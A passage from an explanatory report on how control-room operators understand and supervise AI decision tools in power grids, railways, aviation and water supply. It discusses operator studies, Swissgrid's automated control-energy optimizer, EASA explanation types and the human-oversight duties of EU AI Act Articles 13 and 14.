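The tasks tested whether operators could navigate the tool. Four completed every task without help, and the others needed some. The usability and workload scores are less convincing, because the researchers chose two of the three operators for their excellent results in the first round. Two of the five researchers, including Viebahn, also worked for TenneT. Operators disagreed about how much transparency they needed and were neutral about relying on AI.

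When operators worked freely, they first looked at which hours and lines would be overloaded, then compared the proposed plans and checked the predicted load on each line. The last step was to open a drawing of the substation to see exactly which switches to operate, but some operators skipped it because they already knew. They may have learned to predict what the tool usually recommends, which is useful. But an operator who stops looking could miss an unusual recommendation. Viebahn and colleagues did not include any poor recommendations, and they suggest including some in later tests.

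GridOptions lets operators compare consequences but doesn't show what would make it propose a different plan. Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that operators also can't enter a plan of their own to compare with the tool's, and that the tool doesn't show how uncertain its forecasts are. They suggest an alert when the tool recommends an action for the first time, which would address the risk of skipping the last step.

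Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed grid operators possible arrangements of the grid and asked whether they would switch to each one and, if not, why. The researchers then turned the answers into constraints for optimisation programs. Developers of a learned policy could use the same interview to find out which actions operators would accept and which they would refuse. Comparing those answers with the policy's actions would show the states in which operators expect a different action and therefore most need an explanation.

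A support analyst may read an explanation before the operator does. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found tools of this kind partly developed and in operation at 13 grid companies, where a support team usually runs the simulations and advises the operators. An analyst with half an hour can study a detailed explanation, but has to pass on the important part in a sentence or two. If that summary leaves out the condition for changing the plan, the operator won't know when the advice no longer applies.

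Learned policies for grids have been closer to demonstrations. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents an assistant that uses the same approach as the chess program AlphaZero. The assistant suggests several switching actions, with the predicted effect of each, and leaves the decision to the operator. As with GridOptions, operators can compare outcomes but still have to work out when the suggestions would change.

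### An automatic controller in service

Swissgrid (2026) gives a first-hand account of a controller that acts by itself. The company runs the Swiss transmission grid and must keep electricity production and consumption in balance. When the two differ, it uses control energy, reserves that correct the difference. Its Optimizer program predicts how much control energy the grid will need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them.

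The program began as an advisory tool, and operators were sceptical. They had been activating control energy for decades and asked why a machine should do it better. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took too much time, so the company brought in interns to help run it. Between January and May 2025, a joint team automated it, and operators now check its results regularly.

One of the project's stated goals was to maximize the usage rate. A high rate shows that staff are running the tool, but not that they know when to stop it, and the interns' help makes the rate an even weaker measure of operators' trust. The company does not say whether the program is a learned policy, or how operators found out its limits. An operator supervising it would want to know how large a predicted imbalance must be before the program acts, and which conditions make its predictions unreliable.

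### Evidence from railways and other control rooms

There is even less evidence from railway control rooms. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, searched four research databases for work on how operators interact with AI-based decision support, with a particular focus on railways. They examined 25 studies from roughly the previous ten years in depth. Only two concerned railways, and only one of those dealt with explanations.

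Across all industries, 20 of the 25 studies addressed situation awareness, 12 addressed trust and seven addressed explainability. Only 11 involved users in assessing a system, and three of those also involved users in designing it. The formaldehyde-plant experiment by Abbas and colleagues was one of three studies that covered all three subjects.

Researchers assessed explanations with questionnaires, interviews and technical tools such as Shapley values. One questionnaire asked people to rate the "level of explainability". Mancuso and colleagues do not mention prediction tasks among these methods. A railway company that wanted to know whether its dispatchers could anticipate a learned policy would therefore find almost no evidence and would have to run its own test.

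### Three audiences in aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes three types of explanation by who needs them and when. Mehmeti and colleagues summarise these types, and the table applies them to the tank policy.

| Type | Audience | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Development | People who build the system | The Q-values on both sides of the decision boundary, and the states where training was thin |
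| Operational | People who use the system at work | "Second pump in about 30 minutes at the present rate of fall" |
| Post-operational | People who maintain, oversee or investigate the system later | The level, rate of fall, action and policy version at the moment the tank ran low |

EASA's guidance covers development and post-operational explanations in its assurance chapter, and operational explanations in its human factors chapter. This division is sensible because engineers and operators need different explanations. The records for investigators deserve equal care, because nobody can reconstruct a retrained policy's old decision boundary unless someone has kept the old version.

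EASA warns in a later statement of its approach that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The doctors who let dangerous doses through in the simulated ward illustrate this, since they had the authority to stop the system and an explanation in front of them.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, including some that help to run critical infrastructure. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe a system's capabilities, accuracy and limitations, and any foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous.

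Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system safely. The article specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on automatic output.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The 2027 date would probably apply to a tank policy that served as a safety component of a water supply, and the 2028 date to dosing software that counts as a medical device.

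These duties reach aviation by a separate route. EASA's 2025 proposal set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that contains both articles. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The amendment also changes the EU's main aviation safety regulation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), so the two dates alone don't determine when the duties will apply to an air traffic tool.

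Neither article mentions decision boundaries. "Limitations" most naturally means competence limits, so a supplier could describe the tank policy in detail without stating when the second pump starts.

| Requirement | What a supplier might provide | What the operator still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Describe limitations | "Tested with the level falling at up to 1.5 m an hour" | When the pump starts within that range |
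| Help people interpret the output | "Off: 30, On: 29.6", with a note that these are estimates of future reward | How far the tank is from the switching level |
| Let people override the system | A button that stops the pump | When they are likely to need the button |

There is a good argument that Article 14 requires more than this. Operators can't notice an unexpected start unless they know when to expect one, so a duty to help them detect unexpected behaviour seems to imply that they need some knowledge of the boundary. But the article doesn't state this explicitly, and a supplier could argue that an alarm for abnormal readings is enough.

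The Act also gives no measure of understanding. It doesn't specify what share of a policy's actions an operator should be able to predict, how close to the boundary the test cases should be, or how quickly the operator should answer. The two articles also don't specify whether operators need a new explanation when retraining moves the boundary from two hours before the low limit to one hour before it.

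Technical standards could supply some of these details. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay gives time to put the necessary standards and support in place. A standard for supervised controllers could require suppliers to list the main switching conditions in the units operators use, test operators on states from both sides of each condition, and repeat the test after any update that changes the conditions.
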